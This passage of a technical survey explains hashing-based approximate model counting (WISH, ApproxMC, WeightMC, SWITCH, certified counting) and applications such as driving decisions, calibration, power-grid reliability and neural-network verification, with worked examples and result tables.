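For weighted sums, the guaranteed factor can be any γ above 1. As with WISH, extra copies of the problem tighten the estimate. Reaching a factor of γ multiplies the number of copies the majority vote already needs by 10/log₂ γ, which is 10 for a factor of 2 and 73 for a factor of 1.1. With two goals, the number of searches also grows with the square of 10/log₂ γ, so moving from a factor of 2 to 1.1 takes more than 50 times as many searches, each much larger.

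This guarantee also requires every weight to be positive, because the number of extra variables depends on the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. In the road problem that Li and colleagues use as their main test, any scenario that cuts off the destination has weight zero, so the ratio is infinite and the theorem gives no finite factor.

One problem uses street maps of the area around Central Park in New York, with 30, 345 and 1,044 road segments. Up to 50 random weather events can close roads, with probabilities based on historical records. A planner can strengthen at most 10 percent of the segments and wants to maximise the chance that a destination stays reachable in summer and in winter. The other problem is to design a supply network that offers as many ways as possible to ship goods while keeping the total length of the routes short.

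Li and colleagues compared XOR-SMOO with five evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly modify a population of plans and keep the best. Every run had one hour. In the table, coverage distance is the average distance from each point on the reference frontier to the nearest plan the method found, so lower is better. Hypervolume measures how much of the space of possible values the plans dominate, so higher is better. "Best other" is the best result among the five evolutionary algorithms on that measure.

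| Problem | Coverage distance, XOR-SMOO | Coverage distance, best other | Hypervolume, XOR-SMOO | Hypervolume, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads, 30 segments | 0.009 | 0.051 | 0.796 | 0.787 |
| Roads, 345 segments | 0.045 | 0.154 | 0.861 | 0.859 |
| Roads, 1,044 segments | 0.008 | 0.106 | 0.921 | 0.894 |
| Supply, 7 hubs | 0.017 | 0.050 | 0.248 | 0.215 |
| Supply, 14 hubs | 0.001 | 0.155 | 0.106 | 0.037 |
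| Supply, 16 hubs | below 0.000001 | 0.169 | 0.081 | 0.004 |

XOR-SMOO did best in every test, but its lead in hypervolume on the road networks was at most 3 percent, and on the middle one it was smaller than the variation between runs. Its lead was much clearer on the larger supply networks. The true frontiers are unknown, so the reference frontier consists of the best plans from all six methods. The coverage distance of almost zero on the largest supply network therefore means that XOR-SMOO found nearly all of those plans, but it doesn't measure how close they are to the true optimum.

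The choice of competitors probably also helped. The evolutionary algorithms evaluated each plan with an exact counter, and Li and colleagues chose problems on which one evaluation takes up to about ten minutes. Even at one minute per plan, an algorithm with a population of 40 would not finish its second generation within the hour. The comparison includes no sampling-based method, although sample average approximation was the main alternative in 2016.

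The theorem's guarantee does not cover the experiments either. The program added parity constraints step by step for an hour and kept the plans from the highest level it reached. Reaching 99 percent confidence on the smallest road network would take about 11,000 copies per goal under the paper's formula for plain counts, even without the extra variables for weights.

### When an agent may stop sampling

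Sampling remains the natural choice when the events that matter are common, but the agent must decide how many samples are enough. It would usually rely on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of n samples is likely to stray from the true mean but assumes that n is fixed in advance. An agent that keeps sampling until the evidence looks convincing breaks this assumption, because it has many chances to stop when the average is misleading. *Adaptive Concentration Inequalities for Sequential Decision Problems* (2016), which Ermon wrote with Zhao, Zhou and others, derives a bound that holds whatever rule the agent uses to stop. For values between 0 and 1, the average exceeds the true mean by more than √((0.6 ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + b)/n) at the stopping time with probability at most 12e^(−1.8b), where the user chooses b. At 1,000 samples and a 5 percent risk, the margin is 7.5 percentage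 points, compared with 3.9 for Hoeffding's inequality. In a simulation of 1,000 random walks with a true mean of zero, about a quarter crossed Hoeffding's 5 percent limit at some point within 100,000 steps, and none crossed the new one. A test based on the bound, which decides whether a mean is positive or negative, needed at most a tenth as many samples as two earlier algorithms with similar guarantees. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) uses the inequality to check from samples whether a program treats groups fairly. Kuchibhotla and Zheng (2020) developed tighter bounds of the same kind for bounded variables.

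## Approximate counters since the award and machine-checked guarantees

ApproxMC, which became the standard tool for approximate model counting, came from outside Ermon's group. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi introduced it in *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (2013), the same year as WISH, and it uses the same random parity constraints. ApproxMC only counts, so every weight has to be 0 or 1, but the user can choose the accuracy. Later versions handle much larger formulas, and since 2024 a formally verified program has been able to check the answers.

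### Counting the solutions in one cell

WISH has its solver find the heaviest configuration that satisfies the constraints. ApproxMC has a SAT solver list solutions instead, in four steps:

1. Collect solutions of the formula until their number reaches a threshold, typically a few dozen. If the solver runs out of solutions first, return the exact count.
2. Otherwise, add random parity constraints until fewer solutions than the threshold remain in the chosen cell.
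3. Multiply the number of solutions in that cell by the number of cells, which is 2^m for m constraints.
4. Repeat with fresh constraints and return the median.

*Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* includes a small example in which two pigeons each occupy one or more of five holes and share none. There are 180 such arrangements. One constraint leaves about 90, which is above the threshold of 73, and two leave about 45, so a typical round stops at two constraints and multiplies its result by 4. The median of nine rounds was 184 (4 × 46).

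Counting dozens of surviving solutions gives much more information than checking whether any exist. With pairwise independence, the variance of the number of solutions in a cell is below its average, μ, so the count is typically within √μ of the average. For μ = 45, that is an error of about 15 percent.

The guarantee has two parameters, a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. If the true count is N, the output lies between N/(1 + ε) and (1 + ε)N with probability at least 1 − δ. Most experiments use ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, which gives a factor of 1.8, compared with 16 for WISH. For the pigeons, this puts the answer between 100 and 324 at least four times out of five.

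The proof for the current version shows that a single round misses the range with probability at most 0.36. It is based on the first level at which the average cell fits safely under the threshold. A round can fail by stopping three or more levels before this one, with probability at most 1/62.5, or because the cell is far from its average size at one of the last three levels, with probabilities at most 1/20.7, 1/10.8 and 1/4.9. These four bounds add up to 0.36. The median of nine rounds can be wrong only if at least five rounds fail, which has a probability of at most 0.19.

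Higher accuracy requires a higher threshold, which grows roughly as 1/ε². WISH can also become more accurate by working on several copies of the model at once, but this makes every search larger. The table compares the two increases for a problem with 100 variables, using the threshold formula from the 2013 paper.

| Guaranteed factor | ApproxMC: threshold per cell | ApproxMC: variables per search | WISH: variables per search |
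|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 54 | 100 | 500 |
| 1.5 | 90 | 100 | 700 |
| 1.2 | 358 | 100 | 1,600 |
| 1.1 | 1,198 | 100 | 3,000 |

Listing a thousand solutions takes about a thousand solver runs, but the formula grows only by the clauses that rule out solutions already found, and many small searches usually take far less computation than one large one.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the first version of ApproxMC on more than 200 formulas, with a tolerance of 0.75, a failure probability of 0.1 and a time limit of 20 hours. It finished formulas with up to 33,000 variables. Cachet, an exact counter, was faster on easy formulas but ran out of time on many harder ones. On all 95 formulas that Cachet counted exactly, ApproxMC's answer was within the promised factor of 1.75. The errors added up to 3.3 percent of the total count, but this figure mostly reflects the few formulas with the largest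 counts.

The theorem does not cover one shortcut used in these tests. When the solver spent more than 2,500 seconds on a cell, the program drew new constraints and tried again. Cells that a solver can finish in time may differ in size from the others, so the shortcut could bias the count. The 95 comparisons with Cachet showed no sign of a large bias, but they include only formulas that an exact counter could also solve.

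### Independent supports and a solver for parity

In the first version, a constraint on a formula with 10,000 variables involved about 5,000 of them. Constraints with a logarithmic number of variables are much shorter but split some solution sets badly. In *Distribution-Aware Sampling and Weighted Model Counting for SAT*, Chakraborty, Meel and colleagues (2014) shortened the constraints without weakening the guarantee by drawing their variables only from an independent support, a set of variables whose values determine all the others in every solution.

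For example, a formula that describes a circuit with 100 inputs and 10,000 gates has 10,100 variables. A random constraint over only the inputs involves about 50 variables instead of about 5,050. The inputs determine the output of every gate, so two different solutions always differ on at least one input. A random constraint over the inputs therefore still separates them with probability one half, and the same proof applies.

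When the constraints are over independent supports, a formula's total number of variables is a poor guide to how hard it is to count. A weighted version of the counter using such constraints took 34 seconds on a formula with 24,859 variables and almost 11 hours on one with 1,628. In 2014 the researchers worked out the supports from their knowledge of where each problem came from, but later tools find them automatically.

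A parity constraint on even 50 variables is far too long to write out as clauses, so ApproxMC relies on CryptoMiniSat, which handles parity constraints directly. In *BIRD*, Soos and Meel (2019) profiled ApproxMC and built a new solver framework for it. The framework keeps the parity constraints in memory in both compact and clause form, so the solver can combine them with the clauses of the original formula.

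The counter also reuses work between solver calls. It draws all the constraints for a round in advance and applies only the first m of them, so adding a constraint can only remove solutions. The counter can therefore find the right m with a form of binary search, which tries on the order of log n values per round instead of n. Any solution that satisfies the first seven constraints also satisfies the first six, so the program stores earlier solutions for reuse. The solver also keeps the clauses it has learned, which helps most when it has to prove that no solutions remain.

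Yang and Meel then reduced the number of repetitions in *Rounding Meets Approximate Model Counting* (2023). Their counter, RoundMC, rounds up the number of solutions in a cell if it is unusually low. This makes estimates that are far too low rarer, so the median reaches the same confidence with fewer repetitions. RoundMC was four times as fast as ApproxMC on the formulas that both could solve.

On a standard set of 1,896 formulas, with a tolerance of 0.8 and a limit of 5,000 seconds per formula, adding automatic support detection and rounding to ApproxMC raised the number solved from 1,211 to 1,787, or 94 percent. The average time fell from 3,769 to 625 seconds, counting each unsolved formula as 10,000 seconds.

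### Weighted sums without MAP queries

ApproxMC cannot compute a partition function because it gives every solution the same weight. WISH can, but it relies on MAP queries. Chakraborty and colleagues argued in 2014 that this was a mistake because parity constraints make MAP queries hard to solve, as Ermon and colleagues had already found. MAP solvers work best on models with a nearly tree-like structure, and random parity constraints destroy that structure by linking distant variables. If the solver has to stop early, WISH loses its factor-of-16 guarantee.

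These are serious practical objections, but two other parts of the argument are weaker. Chakraborty and his co-authors described MAP as NP^PP-complete and therefore much harder than satisfiability. That is true of marginal MAP, the problem of choosing an action for many scenarios, but WISH only needs the single heaviest configuration, which an NP oracle can find by binary search over the weights. Chakraborty's group also wrote that Ermon's group had not tried to run the queries to optimality. In the first WISH experiment, however, the solver proved every answer optimal, although the largest model had only 60 variables.

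Their alternative, WeightMC, adapts ApproxMC to weighted counting. It adds parity constraints until the total weight of the solutions in a cell is small enough, then multiplies that total by the number of cells. It needs only a SAT solver and a program that returns the weight of any given solution. Its guarantee has the same form as ApproxMC's, with a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ.

This requires an assumption about the tilt, the ratio between the largest and the smallest weight of any solution. If a formula has 999 solutions of weight 1 and one of weight a million, almost every small cell misses the heavy solution, so the estimate will usually be about 1,000 when the true sum is just over a million. The user therefore gives WeightMC an upper limit r on the tilt, and it lists more solutions per cell when r is larger. With a tolerance of 0.8, it lists up to about 46 × r, which is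 138 solutions for a limit of 3 and 46 million for a limit of a million.

Chakraborty and colleagues considered a small tilt reasonable for many problems of probabilistic inference. A large tilt would mean that one explanation of the evidence is overwhelmingly more likely than another, which they thought unlikely when the probabilities are rough estimates by human experts. This argument is not very convincing for large models, because the weight of a configuration is a product of many factors. If each of 100 factors can vary twofold, the tilt can reach 2^100, even though no single estimate is extreme. Their paper notes that the best general limit on the tilt grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Approximate Weighted First-Order Model Counting* (2020) gives an example from logical rules about a group of n objects, where the tilt is 5^n, or almost ten million for ten objects.

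The experiments used a tilt limit of 3, so the weights were nearly uniform. The table compares some of the running times with those of the SDD package, an exact weighted counter. Each run could use up to 20 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory.

| Formula | Variables | WeightMC (seconds) | SDD (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| or-70 | 140 | 771 | 0.83 |
| s1196a_15_7 | 777 | 3,087 | 2,275 |
| Squaring7 | 1,628 | 39,367 | out of memory |
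| LoginService2 | 11,511 | 322 | out of memory |
| TreeMax | 24,859 | 34 | out of time |
| LLReverse | 63,797 | 1,496 | out of memory |

SDD was generally faster on small formulas, but it finished none of the listed formulas with more than 1,000 variables. Where exact sums were available, WeightMC stayed within its tolerance. Its running time grew roughly in proportion to the tilt limit, as the theory predicts. The researchers did not compare WeightMC with WISH because they could not get WISH to run on their systems. The experiments therefore show that WeightMC scales well when weights are nearly equal, but not which method is better on the strongly varying weights of WISH's Ising models.

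The same paper adapts the method to sampling with an algorithm called WeightGen. Under the tilt assumption, WeightGen returns each solution with a probability within a factor of about 2.7 of the correct one, and each attempt succeeds at least 62 percent of the time. PAWS makes no assumption about the tilt, but its guaranteed success rate at a similar accuracy is much lower.

For large tilts, Chakraborty and colleagues proposed dividing the solutions into bands within which weights differ by at most a factor of 2, and counting each band separately. A tilt of 2^100 then needs about a hundred bands instead of 2^100 times as much work. But every query combines parity constraints with a numerical limit on the weight, and the solvers then available for such limits lacked the special handling of parity constraints that makes WeightMC practical.

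### Two ways to slice the same sum

Meel, one of the critics of WISH, later revised his criticism. *Dual Hashing-based Algorithms for Discrete Integration*, by de Colnet and Meel, shows that WISH and counting by weight bands are two versions of the same calculation. If each configuration is a bar as tall as its weight, and the bars stand in a row from heaviest to lightest, the sum is their total area. WISH divides this area by rank, and the paper's new algorithm, SWITCH, divides it by weight.

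The eight weights from the WISH example were 8, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. WISH estimates the weights at ranks 1, 2, 4 and 8. SWITCH instead estimates how many configurations weigh at least 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the exact counts are 1, 3, 5 and 8. So one configuration weighs at least 8, two more weigh at least 4, another two at least 2, and the last three at least 1. The sum is at least 8 + 8 + 4 + 3 = 23, and the true total is 24. Such a lower sum is always within a factor of 2 of the true total, as it is for WISH. SWITCH estimates each count by adding parity constraints until no configuration of at least that weight satisfies them all.

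De Colnet and Meel measured both methods in calls to an NP oracle. If n is the number of variables and p the number of bits needed to write down a weight, the numbers of calls grow as

- n × log p × log(n/δ) for WISH,
- p × log n × log(p/δ) for SWITCH.

The formulas are identical except that n and p are swapped. For 1,000 variables, 64-bit weights and a failure probability of 0.01, SWITCH needs roughly a twelfth as many calls as WISH. The ratio reverses for 64 variables and 1,000-bit weights. A large tilt makes p large, so WISH suits problems with few variables and extreme weights.

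They also improved the analysis of WISH by using the independence of random parity constraints across any three configurations, not just any two. This let them prove that both methods come within a factor of about 2.8 of the true sum, compared with 16 in the original analysis. For 100 variables and a failure probability of 0.01, their formula also requires fewer repetitions per level, 1,268 compared with about 5,050 in the original.

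De Colnet and Meel write that earlier papers on both sides had called the other approach inferior "without complete evidence". Their paper contains no experiments, so it settles only the theoretical question. It also counts every oracle call the same, however long it takes, whereas the original objection was that the queries in WISH are slow in practice. Both methods need solvers that combine parity constraints with another demanding feature, which is optimisation for WISH and arithmetic on weights for SWITCH. De Colnet and Meel say both kinds of solver are still at an early stage of development.

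### Sparse constraints after 2016

Sparse constraints, which include only a small share of the variables, can leave many solutions in some cells and almost none in others. This matters more for ApproxMC than for the counter that Zhao and colleagues analysed, because a cell twice the average size doubles ApproxMC's estimate. The other counter only requires that, when a set is large, at least one of its members satisfies the constraints more than half of the time.

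Kuck and colleagues accepted this limitation in their 2019 work on adaptive constraints, which improved lower bounds but did not guarantee a particular accuracy. Ermon's group afterwards turned mainly to generative models, which learn to produce new data such as images.

Meel and Akshay kept the accuracy guarantee under sparse constraints by bounding the variance of the cell sizes instead of relying on pairwise independence. Such a bound is enough for ApproxMC's proof, which works with the mean and variance of the cell size. A counter can also combine sparse constraints with independent supports by drawing the constraints over a support that is already small.

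### A certificate for a randomised count

ApproxMC's theorem covers the algorithm, not the program that implements it, so a programming error in the solver could still produce a wrong count. For a search problem, a separate checker can verify the solver's proof. It is less obvious how to check a randomised count, because a correct program can still give a wrong count by chance.

The 2024 certification work by Tan, Yang, Soos, Myreen and Meel has two parts. The first is a proof about the algorithm, which the team had to write only once. They wrote it in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They proved that for every formula and every tolerance up to 1, the answer is within the tolerance with probability at least 1 − δ.

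The second part is a check of each individual run. For each round, the modified counter ApproxMCCert writes down the number of constraints m where it stopped and the solutions it found. The checker, CertCheck, then confirms three things, which for the pigeon example are as follows:

1. m is in the permitted range.
2. At least 73 different solutions satisfy the first m − 1 constraints, so the round did not stop too late.
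3. The solutions listed for m constraints are valid, there are fewer than 73 of them, and no others exist.

Only the last claim, that no other solutions exist, needs a long proof. One of the pigeon rounds listed 51 solutions, so the solver had to prove that the formula has no others. The counter may call its solver many times while searching for m, but the checker ignores those calls because only the final value of m affects the answer. With a failure probability of 0.2, the counter runs nine rounds and so needs nine such proofs, however many variables the formula has.

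The parity constraints also have to be random. A faulty counter could use constraints that systematically produce wrong counts, so a separate source supplies the same random bits to the counter and the checker. The team proved that, whatever the counter does, CertCheck accepts a count outside the tolerance with probability at most δ. This guarantee is close to what Ermon's FLI abstract promised, but it covers only plain counts, not weighted sums or marginal probabilities.

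Existing tools for checking such proofs were too slow because they broke parity reasoning into steps on ordinary clauses. The team designed a proof format in which adding two parity constraints is a single step, and a checker that they verified separately. The new proofs were 30 times smaller on average. With this format, CertCheck verified 1,018 of the 1,202 counts for which ApproxMCCert produced certificates, compared with 623 for the best earlier method.

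Writing certificates slows the counter only slightly. ApproxMC alone solved 1,211 of the 1,896 test formulas, and ApproxMCCert solved 1,202 in a similar time. Checking takes 4.6 times as long as counting on average. The checker and the counter had the same limits of 5,000 seconds and 16 gigabytes, and the checker ran out of memory on 138 certificates and out of time on 46. Solver competitions usually allow checkers about ten times as much time and memory as solvers, so more of these certificates would probably pass under those limits. The rounds could also be checked in parallel.

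The project uncovered several errors. CryptoMiniSat's framework for keeping parity constraints in two forms had a bug that its standard testing with random inputs could not detect. ApproxMC's random bits were slightly biased, and some random seeds could send the program into an endless loop. The published proof of the guarantee also omitted the condition that the tolerance be at most 1, which one of its bounds requires. ApproxMC's developers had not known about any of these errors, and users had not reported them. The team corrected them all.

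A user of a certified count still has to trust the source of random bits, the proof assistant, the translation of the checker into executable code, and the unverified code that reads the files and connects the tools. The certificate also doesn't cover the preprocessing that finds an independent support. If the chosen variables don't determine the rest, the certified number will be the count of distinct settings of those variables, which may be smaller than the number of solutions. The figure of 1,787 solved formulas doesn't apply to certified counting, which supports neither automatic support detection nor rounding. The verified method doesn't include sparse constraints either.

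A certificate's strength also depends on the failure probability, which was 0.2 in the experiments. The theorem alone therefore allows one certified answer in five to be wrong, although the 2013 tests suggest that real errors are much rarer. Lowering the failure probability to 0.001 would take roughly 120 rounds instead of nine, each with its own proof.

### Approximate and exact counters

Exact counters have also improved. They split a formula by the value of one variable at a time, and when the remainder falls into parts that share no variables, they count each part separately and multiply the results. They store each part's count for reuse. *GANAK* (Sharma et al., 2019) saves memory by storing a short fingerprint of each part instead of the part itself. Two different parts can have the same fingerprint, so there is a small chance of a wrong answer, but every count in the paper's tests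 was exact.

GANAK solved more formulas than ApproxMC3, then the current version of ApproxMC, and had a better average time. Sharma et al. also found that simplifying the formulas beforehand helped exact counters and slowed approximate ones. ApproxMC has improved considerably since then, and the 2024 figures come from a separate experiment, so the two results cannot be used to rank the current programs. Still, the 2019 comparison shows that an approximate counter is not always faster. Exact counters do well when a formula breaks up into small independent parts, while ApproxMC's performance depends more on the size of the independent support and on how quickly the solver handles the parity constraints.

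This supports the 2013 advice from Chakraborty and colleagues to run an exact counter first with a short time limit and turn to ApproxMC if that fails. They recommended methods that give only upper or lower bounds as a last resort.

Researchers also compare counters at a regular competition. *The Model Counting Competitions 2021-2023* (2025) describes its four problems: plain counting, weighted counting, and a projected version of each. A projected count is the number of different settings of some chosen variables, ignoring the rest. The organisers say it is difficult to select suitable formulas from the very large number available. They ask researchers to look at each counter's strengths and weaknesses instead of judging it by whether it improved from one competition to the next. They also expect certified counting to attract great interest over the next few years, especially if counting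 proves useful for verification.

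## What guaranteed probabilities do for a self-driving car

A self-driving car that estimates the probability of a neighbouring car cutting in uses that estimate to choose an action. Ermon told the Future of Life Institute that a system that mistakes a probability of 0.1 for 0.01 might make a fatal decision. The decision determines how accurate the estimate has to be and how useful a guarantee of its accuracy is.

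### When to brake

Suppose that braking now carries a loss of 1 unit, for the discomfort and the risk of being hit from behind, and that a collision carries a loss of 20. Suppose also that a cut-in always ends in a collision unless the car has already braked. If p is the probability of a cut-in, driving on carries an average loss of 20p, so the car should brake if 20p exceeds 1, which means p exceeds 0.05. In general, the threshold is the loss from braking divided by the loss from a collision.

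Ermon's two numbers lie on opposite sides of this threshold. If p is really 0.1 but the car estimates it at 0.01, it keeps driving, at an average cost of 2, when braking would have cost 1.

With WISH, p would be a ratio of two estimated sums and could be off by a factor of up to 256. An estimate of 0.01 would then mean that p lies between 0.00004 and 1, which is too wide a range to help the car. It could safely drive on only if the estimate were below 0.0002.

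Running WISH on several copies of the model tightens the range. With eight copies, the estimate of each sum is within a factor of 1.41 of the true value, so the estimate of p is within a factor of 2. An estimate of 0.01 then puts p between 0.005 and 0.02, well below the threshold, so the car can drive on.

| Copies | Guaranteed factor for p | Range of p if the estimate is 0.01 | Estimates that leave the decision open |
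|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 0.00004 to 1 | 0.0002 to 12.8 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.0006 to 0.16 | 0.003 to 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.0025 to 0.04 | 0.0125 to 0.2 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.005 to 0.02 | 0.025 to 0.1 |
| 16 | 1.41 | 0.007 to 0.014 | 0.035 to 0.07 |

(The first row goes above 1 because the ratio of two rough estimates can exceed 1.) Four copies are enough to settle the decision when the estimate is 0.01. The case that worried Ermon is harder. If p is 0.1, eight copies can return anything from 0.05 to 0.2, and an estimate of 0.07 would leave the decision open. The car needs about 16 copies to be sure of reaching a decision.

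A cautious car would brake whenever the guarantee left the decision open, so a loose guarantee would cause needless braking instead of accidents. But with a single copy, the car would brake for almost every neighbour.

### The time a car has

Eight copies of a 100-variable model have 800 variables, and each parity constraint involves about 400 of them. If each of the two sums fails at most once in 200 times, their ratio fails at most once in 100. By the simpler argument that gave 80 repetitions per level for 100 variables, 90 repetitions are enough at each of the 800 levels, so the two sums together take 144,000 queries.

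Suppose the car is travelling at 108 km/h and has a tenth of a second to decide, during which it covers three metres. Even with 1,000 processor cores, each query would have to finish in 0.7 milliseconds. The 2013 tests used grids of 100 variables, an eighth the size of the car's problem. Many of those queries were still unfinished after 15 minutes, more than a million times that limit.

Stopping the queries early does not help with this decision, because it leaves only lower bounds on the two sums, which put no limit on their ratio in either direction.

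Reducing the failure probability takes much less computation than reducing the error. A car that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so a failure probability of 1 percent could leave 360 of them outside the guarantee. Cutting the risk to one in a million for the whole hour takes only about 2.5 times as many repetitions.

Two other methods need less computation. GumbelMIP draws exact samples, so the car can count cut-ins directly. If p were 0.05 or more, the chance of seeing two or fewer cut-ins in 200 samples would be less than 0.3%. When only two samples contain a cut-in, the car can therefore drive on with high confidence after 200 solver runs on the original 100 variables. But in the published tests, a single sample from a grid of 64 variables could take minutes, even without a proof that it was exact.

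The other method is to use a counter such as ApproxMC. At its usual tolerance, each count is within a factor of 1.8 of the true value, so a ratio of two counts is within a factor of 3.24. That is accurate enough to settle an estimate of 0.01 without any copies. But the method works only when every weight is 0 or 1, and at the usual failure probability of 0.2 per count, the ratio could fall outside that bound up to two times in five.

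### A correct answer from the wrong model

Every figure so far assumes the model is accurate. Ermon told the institute that if the data behind a model are incomplete, there is "no guarantee that the number that you get" has anything to do with the real probability. The institute's article gives the example of a model that leaves out black ice. Invented numbers can illustrate the consequences.

Suppose the neighbouring car has begun to move over, and the planner can either brake at once or wait. If it waits, a collision follows only if the brakes then fail to stop the car in time. The model has learned from dry roads that the probability of this is 0.02. The car waits because this is below the threshold of 0.05. An exact method would also return 0.02, with a valid certificate.

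Now suppose it is a freezing morning with a one in ten chance of ice, and that on ice the brakes fail to stop the car 90 percent of the time. The real probability of a collision is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.108, more than twice the threshold, so the car should have braked. More computing time would not reveal the mistake, because the calculation itself is correct.

Better inference can make such an error harder to notice, because a certified range of 0.01 to 0.04 looks more trustworthy than a rough guess. The 2015 project dealt only with inference.

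### Calibration

Ermon's group turned to the accuracy of the models themselves soon afterwards. A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 0.1 happen about 10 percent of the time. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, proposed a simple correction for models that predict a quantity, such as a distance or a day's sales, together with a range of uncertainty:

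1. For each past case, look up the probability that the model gave to outcomes at or below the one that occurred.
2. For every probability level, count how often the outcome fell below the model's limit for that level.
3. Fit a rising curve through these counts and use it to relabel future forecasts.

If only 80 of 100 outcomes fell below the limit that the model labelled 95 percent, the corrected model relabels it 80 percent. The method treats the model as a black box, so it also works for neural networks.

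The researchers tested the method on eight small datasets with up to 8,192 examples. It reduced a neural network's calibration error on all eight, for example from 0.102 to 0.021 on fuel consumption data. For a linear model, it reduced the error on six and increased it slightly on two. The test closest to driving was estimating depth from photographs, where the calibration error fell from 0.055 to 0.024.

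Unlike the guarantee of WISH, this one needs no solver and no model of how the variables interact. It holds only as the amount of data grows toward infinity, and only if future cases come from the same source as past ones. Kuleshov and colleagues acknowledge that a shift in the data can make the corrected forecasts worse. A correction fitted on dry roads could therefore fail on ice as well.

Calibration alone also doesn't make a forecast useful. Suppose 3 percent of neighbouring cars cut in. A forecaster that gives 0.03 for every car is perfectly calibrated, but a car that brakes only above a threshold of 0.05 would never brake, at an average loss of 0.6 per neighbour. If all the cut-ins come from the tenth of drivers who have been weaving between lanes, a forecaster that gives 0.3 for them and 0 for everyone else is also calibrated, and the car now brakes only for the weavers, at an average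 loss of 0.1. The second forecaster is more useful because it separates risky drivers from safe ones, a quality statisticians call sharpness.

A year later, Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues applied the correction to agents that learn a model of their surroundings and plan with it (*Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). The agent sets aside some of its experience, uses it to correct the model's probabilities and then plans as before. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the corrected agent came close to the best known performance after about 180,000 steps. The researchers report that it needed half as many samples as the previous leading method.

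They also simulated a shop that ordered perishable goods. Calibration cut combined waste and unmet demand from 20,506 to 16,793 units, a drop of 18 percent (the text gives 14). The uncalibrated agent wasted less but ran out of stock almost twice as often. In a third set of tests, an agent learned by trial and error which option gave the highest reward. Calibration made no difference on artificial data that fitted the agent's assumptions, but it usually helped on real data that did not, and it nearly tripled the reward on a census dataset.

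Malik and colleagues prove that a calibrated model gives the right average value for any fixed way of acting, if the number of possible states is finite. As the weaving drivers show, a correct average is not enough to find the best way of acting. They note that calibration matters for safety, since an agent that is wrongly 90 percent sure of staying in a safe area is more likely to leave it. They name autonomous driving as an application but do not include a driving test.

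Later methods changed when the correction happens and what it guarantees. *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* (2021) compares a newer correction with the 2018 one and measures how much each reduces accuracy. *Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression* (2024) moves calibration into training. Ermon co-wrote *Calibration by Distribution Matching* (2023), which does the same, and *Modular Conformal Calibration* (2022), which draws on conformal prediction.

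Conformal prediction gives a guarantee even with little data. Suppose 99 past forecasts are ranked by the size of their error. If the next case comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the new ranking. The chance that it is no larger than the 95th smallest past error is therefore at least 95 percent, whatever the model. However, the guarantee is an average over cases and assumes that future driving conditions resemble those in the data.

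### What driving systems use instead

None of the hashing work described so far reports a test in a car. Companies publish little about their driving software, so some may use hashing privately, but the timings above make that unlikely.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) write in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that driving systems rely on neural networks for perception, prediction, planning and control. A prediction network typically takes the recent movements of nearby cars and returns a few likely paths for each, with their probabilities. It does this in a single pass without summing over configurations, so there is no partition function to approximate, and the problem Ermon set out to solve in 2015 does not arise. All the error is in the model, so the important question is whether cars take the paths given a probability of 0.1 one time in ten.

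Engineers then have to find out how safe the whole system is, and the simplest way is to drive it. Dalrymple and colleagues write that a million miles without a test driver stepping in suggest a failure rate below one per million miles. That is weak evidence, since a car that averages one failure per million miles would pass the test 37 percent of the time. Reaching 95 percent confidence takes three million miles without a failure. The result also assumes that conditions stay the same, and they note that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them.

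Another method combines the failure rates of the car's parts. If a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and the misses are independent, they both miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. But if a snowstorm blinds them together, the rate could be close to one in 1,000. The one-in-a-million figure would then be another correct calculation from a wrong model, because the model assumes independence.

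### Power grids and small neural networks

Hashing-based counting has been used for problems that don't need an immediate answer. One is computing the reliability of a power grid, the probability that two points stay connected when lines fail at random. This problem is #P-complete. *Constrained Counting and Sampling* (2018) describes RelNet, a framework that turns it into model counting, and says that most approximate methods cannot guarantee the quality of their estimates in advance.

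A power grid with three lines shows how the translation works. One line connects a power station directly to a town, and the other two connect them through a substation. Each line fails with probability 1/8, the same as the chance that three coin tosses all come up tails. Three tosses for each line give 512 equally likely outcomes. The direct line works in 448 of them, and in another 49 it fails but both other lines work. The town therefore keeps its power in 497 outcomes and loses it in 15, a failure probability of 2.9 percent.

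A counter should count the 15 failures instead of the 497 successes. An answer within a factor of 1.8 then puts the failure probability between 1.6 and 5.3 percent, which is useful to a planner. The same factor applied to the successes would put the success probability between 54 and 100 percent. *Principled Network Reliability Approximation* (2018) takes the same counting-based approach to networks in general.

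The other use is checking neural networks. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) presents NPAQ, a tool for binarized networks, whose weights are all +1 or −1 and whose units are either on or off. Each unit compares a count of its inputs with a limit, so the whole network can be written as a logical formula. NPAQ adds the property being checked, such as "the network misclassifies this image", and uses ApproxMC to count the inputs that satisfy both.

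The researchers encoded 84 networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters into 1,056 formulas, the largest with about 3.5 million variables. NPAQ solved 97.1 percent of the formulas within 24 hours each, at a tolerance of 0.8 and a failure probability of 0.2. The largest type of network accounted for 27 of the 31 failures. Tighter guarantees took much longer. On one formula, reducing the tolerance from 0.8 to 0.1 raised the solving time from 20 minutes to almost nine hours but barely changed the count.

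The table shows results for four types of network that read handwritten digits from black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels. The last two columns give the average share of altered images that each network got wrong.

| Correct on unaltered images | Wrong with up to 2 pixels changed | Wrong with 5 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | 11.1% | 22.3% |
| 79% | 15.6% | 27.9% |
| 80% | 10.3% | 24.0% |
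| 88% | 13.2% | 38.7% |

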